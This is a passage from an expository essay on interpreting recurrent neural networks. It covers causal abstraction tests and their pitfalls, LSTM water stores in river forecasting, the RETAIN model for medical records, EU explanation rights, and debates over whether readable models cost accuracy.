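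For the input A A B C, L is true and R is false, so the output is "no". For A B C C, L is false. If we run the algorithm on A A B C but replace L with its value from A B C C, both L and R are false and the output becomes "yes". To test whether a network works this way, we find the part of its hidden state that is supposed to hold L. We copy that part from the run on A B C C into the run on A A B C and check whether the output changes to "yes". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always give the same output. Researchers measure this with intervention accuracy, the percentage of tested interventions for which the two outputs match.

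Because networks spread information over many units, researchers first translate the hidden state with an alignment map. This is a reversible function $\phi$ that turns the state into new coordinates, some of which hold the variable ($v$) while the others hold the rest ($r$). After running both inputs, the researchers combine $v$ from the source, here A B C C, with $r$ from the base, here A A B C, and translate back:

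$$h' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(v^{\text{source}},\, r^{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

The network then continues from $h'$. In the two-unit network, we could copy only the phrase's sentiment by using a map whose new coordinates are the sum and difference of the units.

Researchers usually have to learn the map $\phi$. They fix the number of coordinates for each variable and adjust $\phi$ until the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. This is a weakness because the procedure used to find the algorithm in the network is also trained to produce the algorithm's answers.

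### Why unrestricted maps can find any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the map may be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network for which the following conditions hold:

- The possible inputs could be numbered one by one, as all finite texts could.
- Different inputs always lead to different hidden states, in every layer.
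- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values that real inputs can produce, as in the example above. Roughly, such a map is possible because the hidden state still identifies the entire input. A sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and select a hidden state that gives that output. This resembles Kolen's objection to extracted automata, since the observer's choice of description produces the result. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

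Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost certainly meet the second condition if their numbers have unlimited precision, but a recurrent network that discards information does not. For example, the sign-flipping network for the odd-or-even task stores the same value after "10" and "01". A different algorithm for the task could remember the first symbol separately from whether the remaining symbols contain an odd number of 1s. If we run that algorithm on "10" and copy in the first symbol from "01", its answer should change from odd to even. In the network, the two states are identical, so copying any part of one into the other changes nothing, and no map can make the algorithm fit. The test is therefore most informative about networks that keep only the information their task requires.

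### Algorithms found in untrained networks

A theorem that certain maps exist doesn't show that researchers can find them in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this with a small three-layer feedforward network on the matching task, where each symbol was a short list of numbers. Intervention accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but not with non-linear ones. The linear result alone might have suggested that the network no longer held the separate matches there. Even on the untrained network, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%. But for an algorithm that simply copies the first symbol, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because the maps were still not powerful enough.

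The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of transformer language models. In a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names in a variable and uses it to choose between them. Of the four sizes tested, only the two largest learned the task. But with a non-linear map, intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size.

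An untrained model has no learned procedure for choosing a name, so the map must have supplied the procedure itself. The researchers had tested the map on sentences held out from its training, but this did not reveal the problem. The map failed a stricter test, in which the sentences contained only names that were absent from its training sentences.

Researchers who allow only linear maps can miss information that a network uses, as when a search for directions missed the onion representations in small GRUs. But if they allow any map, they can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Earlier researchers faced the same problem when choosing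 between simple and powerful classifiers for probes, and never settled it.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before it became a practical one for neural networks. An early proposal was that a physical system implements an algorithm if some mapping connects the system's states to the algorithm's states and preserves the transitions between them. Critics objected that this makes implementation trivial, because with enough freedom in the mapping, almost anything implements almost any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a mapping must also preserve the effects of interventions, so that it correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed part of the system.

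This is a stronger requirement, but the choice of mapping still matters. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the matching task with yes-or-no symbols. One part of the system holds L, the left match, and another holds the final answer, which says whether L and R are equal. No part holds R. But R is true exactly when L equals the final answer, so we can translate these two parts into L and R without losing information. The translated system is the original algorithm, with a separate variable for each match. Geiger and colleagues count this translation as exact, provided that we translate the interventions too. Setting L while keeping R fixed requires changing both parts at once.

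Whether the system "really" computes R seems to depend partly on which interventions we accept as basic. Geiger and colleagues recognize that loose rules for mappings would let researchers attribute too many representations to a system. They argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. On this view, a description of a network is valuable if it lets people predict what the network will do in cases they have not examined. The map that failed on new names did not meet this standard.

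### Linear maps can be misleading too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps, which had seemed a safe if limiting choice, can mislead. A linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network's state, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. The property then appears to control the output.

Suppose a network stores the gender of a sentence's subject as $g$ and its grammatical number as $n$. It chooses "are" if $n$ is positive and "is" if $n$ is negative, regardless of $g$. A linear map gives the state new coordinates, $a = g$ and $b = n - g$, so $g = a$ and $n = a + b$.

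| State | $g$ | $n$ | $a$ | $b$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman" | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | is |
| "The man", with $a$ copied from "The woman" | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | are |

Copying $a$ changed the verb only because the map's definition of $b$ ties $n$ to $g$. This makes it seem, absurdly, that a female subject causes a plural verb.

*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs form groups that are tight enough and far enough apart. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, the linear maps researchers use most. The experiments again used transformers. In a Pythia model with about a billion weights, a map slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

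Nobody would believe that result, but the other main example could easily have fooled researchers. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. People add by carrying a one, and a benchmark for interpretability methods lists this as a plausible step for the model too. If the model does carry a one in 27 + 64 = 91, replacing "carry" with "no carry" from another sum should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carried one, but the more flexible map found it.

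Sutter and colleagues checked whether the model uses what the map had found by removing the two dimensions involved. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. When they applied the same kind of map to subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions could line up. These results are good evidence that the carried one found by the map was an artifact, but they aren't conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, and the model may still carry a one in some other way.

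### Limiting the maps and testing them on new cases

Researchers can avoid this dilemma by proposing a particular non-linear code before fitting the map. Csordás and colleagues did this with onion representations, fitting only one vector per symbol and one scale per position for their edits. Such a map can represent a non-linear code but has little capacity to implement an algorithm that the model doesn't use. However, someone has to think of the right code first.

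Another approach is to limit how a map may mix parts of the state. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider a state divided into blocks that each hold one concept. They prove that researchers can change the coordinates inside each block in any reversible way, and rearrange the coordinates, without destroying any causal abstraction built on those blocks, but that every other change destroys at least one such abstraction. For example, suppose two blocks hold the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_1$ is replaced with a bit that is 1 when the two differ. The operation "set $x_1$ to 0" then becomes "copy the second bit into the first", which no longer sets a block to a fixed value.

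Under this result, maps can be very complex within a block but cannot mix blocks. However, researchers need to know the blocks first, and finding them is a large part of the problem in an LSTM. Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea only in a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs.

Comparing models also helps test an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements an algorithm. Its method estimates whether two models work the same way without first describing how either works. It makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether one model's hidden states resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of the first model's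 own variants. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1.

Sun and Toneva compare models' hidden states by how well a linear function translates one set into the other. They tested their method on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. Each transformer checked whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Models with the same algorithm got high similarity scores. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting models. If the method works more widely, researchers could explain a small model and check whether the explanation carries over to a larger one. But it may miss similarities between non-linear codes because the comparison is linear.

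Studies of LSTMs provide less evidence on causal abstraction than on attribution. Arras and colleagues, Hao, and both sides of the attention debate worked with LSTMs, while the experiments on untrained networks and false linear features used feedforward networks and transformers. The mathematics does not depend on those designs, so someone who fits a map to an LSTM should expect the same risks. A sensible precaution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained LSTM and see whether it does equally well. It also helps to test the explanation on cases that differ in kind from those used to develop it, as Lakretz and colleagues did when they used their agreement circuit to predict errors on nested sentences.

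## When is an explanation needed, and when is a simpler model better?

Someone who relies on an LSTM can ask for an explanation of it, test its predictions more thoroughly, or replace it with a model that is easier to understand. River forecasting and medicine are useful cases for comparing these options, because recurrent networks have long been used in both fields and mistakes can be fatal.

### Snow and soil moisture inside river-forecasting LSTMs

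Hydrologists use LSTMs to predict a river's flow from the weather in its catchment, the area that drains into it. Traditional models explicitly track the water held in snow, soil and the ground. An LSTM isn't built to track these quantities, so researchers have searched its cell state for values that came to represent them during training.

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a ten-unit LSTM for each of two US catchments. In the LSTM for the snowy catchment, they found a cell whose value rose and fell with the snowpack. According to integrated gradients, precipitation raised the cell's value and sunshine lowered it, but only at temperatures around or below freezing. During the spring melt, the forecasts depended on the previous 140 to 150 days of weather, back to the start of winter, compared with fewer than 20 days in summer.

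Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, looked for water stores spread over several cells. They trained one LSTM on 669 British catchments and used linear probes to read soil moisture and snow from its whole cell state. The median correlation was 0.85 to 0.90 for the three upper soil layers, 0.77 for the deepest layer, and 0.84 for snow in the 33 catchments with enough snow. Squaring the snow correlation shows that the probe explains about 71% of the variation, not the 84% they report. As a control, they paired the LSTM's states with soil moisture from other catchments or other times, and the probes did worse.

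The control makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't show that the forecasts depend on what the probes found. Any network that remembers past temperature and precipitation holds much of the information needed to calculate snow depth, whether or not its forecasts use snow depth. A better test would be to empty the apparent snow store in February and see whether the forecast for May falls. Both studies also compared the LSTM mainly with snow and soil moisture calculated by other models, because almost no direct measurements exist for whole catchments.

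### LSTMs that conserve water

Another approach is to give the cells a physical meaning from the start. In the mass-conserving LSTM, which Hoedt and colleagues introduced in 2021, the cell state holds water in millimeters. The gates divide each day's precipitation among the cells and determine how much water leaves them. A "trash cell" collects water that leaves without reaching the river, for instance by evaporation. The network therefore always satisfies

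$$\text{new storage} = \text{old storage} + \text{precipitation} - \text{river flow} - \text{losses}$$

A relaxed version can also add or remove water, to allow for sources missing from precipitation data, such as springs. The table compares these networks by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one as accurate as always predicting the river's average flow.

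| Test | Ordinary LSTM | Strict conservation | Relaxed conservation | Traditional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 US catchments (median) | 0.77 | 0.76 | – | 0.65 |
| Colorado, trained on local data | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Colorado, trained on 532 catchments | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Colorado, local data on a 4-km grid | – | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The medians come from *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023). The other rows come from *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a single snowy catchment.

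Requiring the model to conserve water barely reduced its accuracy across the 530 catchments. In Colorado, the requirement improved accuracy when training used many catchments, but a result from a single catchment is weak evidence. *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* (2025) reports that over 531 US catchments, relaxing the requirement gave better results than enforcing it strictly, but the ordinary LSTM performed best.

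Even very small networks can do well. Wang and Gupta (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, built water-conserving networks with one to five water stores and fitted them separately to each of 513 US catchments. On another score with a maximum of 1, the best of these networks and the best LSTMs both had a median of 0.90, but the networks had an average of 69 weights and the LSTMs 116. Networks limited to two stores reached 0.87 if the stores could share information. But this comparison leaves out one of the LSTM's main advantages, because hydrologists usually train a single LSTM on hundreds of catchments at once.

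### A labeled store can hold the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues also checked what the stores in their grid-based networks contained. The stores tracked soil moisture well over time, with correlations of up to 0.8, but they did not track snow. Flow into the trash cell began in November and peaked in February, while the real snowpack kept growing until about April. In summer, when evaporation from the mountains increases, the trash cell received almost nothing. The strict network was discarding the winter's snow, so it had too little water for the high flows of June. The relaxed network also discarded snow, but compensated by creating water in May and June.

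The training procedure probably encouraged this. The networks start every forecast with empty stores, and the strict one reads only 60 days of weather. Discarding snow gives the right answer for a February forecast, because the snow won't reach the river for months. But a forecast for June 1 starts in early April, so January's snow never enters the network's stores. A longer window may not be enough, since the relaxed network read 180 days of weather and still kept no clear record of snow.

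Anyone who took the trash cell's label literally would have misunderstood the network. But the label also helped the researchers find the mistake, because it gave them a quantity in millimeters to compare with snow and evaporation. Wang and Gupta warn that labels in their small networks can mislead in the same way, because a "snow" unit and a "soil" unit may not keep those roles once training has adjusted them to match river flow.

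### Testing a flood model from outside

Researchers can also test a model's behavior without explaining it. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 hydrologic models through 37 tests of physical consistency. Eighteen of the tests run the same case at least twice, changing something such as the air temperature or the size of a storm, and compare the results. The paper also shows why the usual accuracy score, NSE, is not enough. A simple model with a hidden 15% water loss still scored 0.93, compared with 0.97 for a model that loses none.

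One of the 32 was an LSTM with published weights, from the family of models behind a global flood-forecasting system. It failed six of the 11 tests that could be run on it. When storms were increased to ten times the largest in the record, the LSTM predicted that only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain would reach the river, although the soil in the test could not have absorbed the rest. In another test, adding rain lowered the predicted flow on some later days. The researchers had to make up some of the LSTM's inputs and assume an average catchment, so these failures may not carry over to the operational system.

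Five versions of a water-conserving network balanced their water budgets almost perfectly, but each failed two to six other tests. AI models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them and traditional models passed 76%, so neither type is a safe choice by default. Twenty-six tests did not apply to the LSTM, mostly because it predicts only river flow and those tests need quantities such as evaporation or stored water.

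Flood authorities also have to give the public reasons, such as "prolonged precipitation over saturated soils". In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) tried to extract such reasons from an LSTM. They sorted its high-flow predictions into six groups by their SHAP scores and gave the groups names such as "delayed snowmelt". A second network estimates the probability of each group from the LSTM's hidden state. A weighted sum of the six probabilities, with weights that depend on the catchment, has to reproduce the LSTM's prediction.

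In the median catchment, this reproduced the LSTM's high-flow predictions with an NSE of 0.70, so about 30% of the variation remained unexplained. Another weakness is that the flood-type probabilities also have to encode flood size. If the second network assigns two floods in the same catchment a 100% probability of being flash floods, the sum gives them the same size. To distinguish a large flash flood from a small one, the network has to assign one of them a lower probability of being a flash flood.

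### RETAIN, a readable network for medical records

In medicine, the best-known attempt at a readable recurrent network is RETAIN, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues presented in 2016. It reads a patient's record as a series of visits, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The model turns each visit into a vector $v_j$. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a single weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit, and the other produces a vector of weights $\beta_j$ for the entries of $v_j$. The model adds up the weighted visits:

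$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

A linear layer turns $c$ into a score. Because every step after the weights is linear, the score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each code and a constant. A doctor could see, for example, that a diagnosis from two years ago added 0.4 to a patient's score.

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on predicting heart failure from the records of a large US health provider. They measured how often a model gives a higher score to a patient who later developed heart failure than to one who did not. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both did so 87.1% of the time, so the readable design did not reduce performance on this task. Logistic regression on counts of the codes, the simplest of the three models, did so 79.0% of the time.

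However, only the step from RETAIN's weights to its prediction is readable. Ordinary recurrent networks compute the weights, and nothing in the design explains why the weights take the values they do. Suppose a drug on a later visit makes an earlier diagnosis less dangerous. The network could lower the weight of the earlier visit, and the drug would get no credit for the change. The word "not" likewise got no credit for its effect in the two-unit network under methods that give gates no credit.

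Clinicians need more than a list of feature contributions. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) surveyed intensive-care and emergency clinicians. They wanted to know which of a patient's features influenced a prediction, so they could compare these with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and when it was likely to be wrong, and they saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. RETAIN helps identify the influential features, but finding out when it is likely to be wrong requires testing it on many patients.

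### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People can contest such a decision and demand human intervention. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision, in the case of a woman who was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

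Publishing an LSTM's weights would therefore not satisfy the law, but rerunning the LSTM with different data might. Suppose a lender's LSTM reads 24 months of payments. Trying every change to one or two months takes 300 runs, after which the lender could truthfully say, "If you had paid on time in March and April, we would have approved the loan." Integrated gradients and Shapley values are less suitable because their scores do not reliably show whether a change would raise or lower the output. Contextual decomposition is also less suitable, since it scores what a part of the record contributes by itself, not what would happen if that part were different. Even the rerun shows only which changes would have altered one decision, and a court could still ask for the general principles behind the decisions.

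Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies when an organization uses certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, in a decision that seriously affects someone. Unlike the GDPR rule, it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

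Under the act, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would keep that date but delay the rules that define high-risk systems, and so determine which systems the article covers, to as late as December 2027. People could then have a right to an explanation before those rules take effect, so it is unclear how much they can demand in late 2026.

Neither law gives much right to an explanation in this section's two main cases. A river forecast is not a decision about an individual and uses no personal data. A heart-failure score that a doctor only considers is not a purely automated decision, and Article 86 does not cover most medical software, which is high-risk under the act's rules for products. Emergency triage is an exception because it is on the list of uses the article covers.

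### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that need no separate explanation. In Rudin's view, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, especially for data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of past offenses. Rudin's main example is a set of three short rules, based on age, sex and criminal history, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin also argues more generally that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

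The hydrology results partly support Rudin's view. The small water-conserving networks matched LSTMs trained on the same single catchments. But the traditional models, which hydrologists understand best, were much less accurate than the LSTM in the comparison over 530 catchments. Replacing them with the LSTM would make sense if the extra accuracy improved flood warnings.

The snow error raises a different problem. Rudin's argument relies on there being many equally good models, but models that put the water in different places cannot all be right, so some of the interpretable ones may be wrong about the world. Wang and Gupta found such differences when they fitted two families of water-conserving models to each catchment. The selected design was the same for both families in only 34% of catchments. An interpretable model is still easier to correct, which is a good reason to prefer it when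 the accuracies are close.

In medicine, the answer depends on what counts as readable. Logistic regression was clearly less accurate than the recurrent networks at predicting heart failure. RETAIN was not clearly less accurate, but it still computes its weights with recurrent networks that nobody has explained, so by Rudin's standard it is at best a compromise.

### Can good test results replace an explanation?

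London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still aren't certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Medical theories have also supported treatments that turned out not to work. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this unreliable, verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. Requiring an interpretable but less accurate system could harm patients.

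Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, and that there are often other ways to reach them. These goals include justifying a decision, detecting discrimination and resolving a conflict between a doctor's judgment and a model's output. For example, a model's track record can justify relying on it, and statistics on its outputs can reveal discrimination.

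*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a well-known case that shows how ordinary validation can fail. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-learning system produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home could have killed them. The researchers rejected a neural network, the most accurate model, because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

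In a test on more patients from the same hospitals, the model would have scored better for making the mistake. London could reply that the test has to match the use. A trial of sending patients home would have revealed the danger, but only by seriously harming some of them, whereas reading the rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk. This is a strong argument for readable models when the data reflect decisions that using the model would change.

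Flood forecasts fit London's and Krishnan's view better, because a forecast does not change the weather or how the catchment responds to it. Researchers can also simulate extreme storms without risk to anyone. Li and colleagues did this and found, without having to explain the LSTM, that it responded too weakly to extreme rain. But someone has to think of each test, and looking inside a model can suggest what to test. For example, a hydrologist who found that a network discards snow would know to test its forecasts after unusually snowy winters.

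### The link between a model and the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists can learn about the world from a model without knowing most details of how it works. Their understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. The link is fairly strong for a network that recognizes melanoma from photographs, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. It is weak for a network meant to detect sexual orientation from faces, even if the network is accurate on its test photographs.

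This describes well what went wrong with snow in Colorado. The researchers knew the network's equations and could follow every millimeter of water through it, but they still needed independent snow data to discover that the model's water losses did not occur in the mountains. In the pneumonia case, the link between asthma and survival was real, but it resulted from intensive care, which the proposed use of the model would have taken away.

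The link is harder to establish in fields without well-tested laws. In *Long short-term memory networks and laglasso for bond yield forecasting*, Nunes, Gerding and colleagues (2020) recorded the signals inside an LSTM that predicts bond yields and explained them with economic and market variables. Hydrologists can check a suspected snow cell against the physics of melting, but economists have no comparable law to test whether a signal reflects how the market works.

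Sullivan's account is about understanding the world, so it does not cover everyone who asks for an explanation. A borrower rejected by a lender's LSTM may not care whether missed payments lead to defaults. The borrower wants to know which payments counted against them and whether the lender's records are correct, and they cannot learn that from more research on lending in general.
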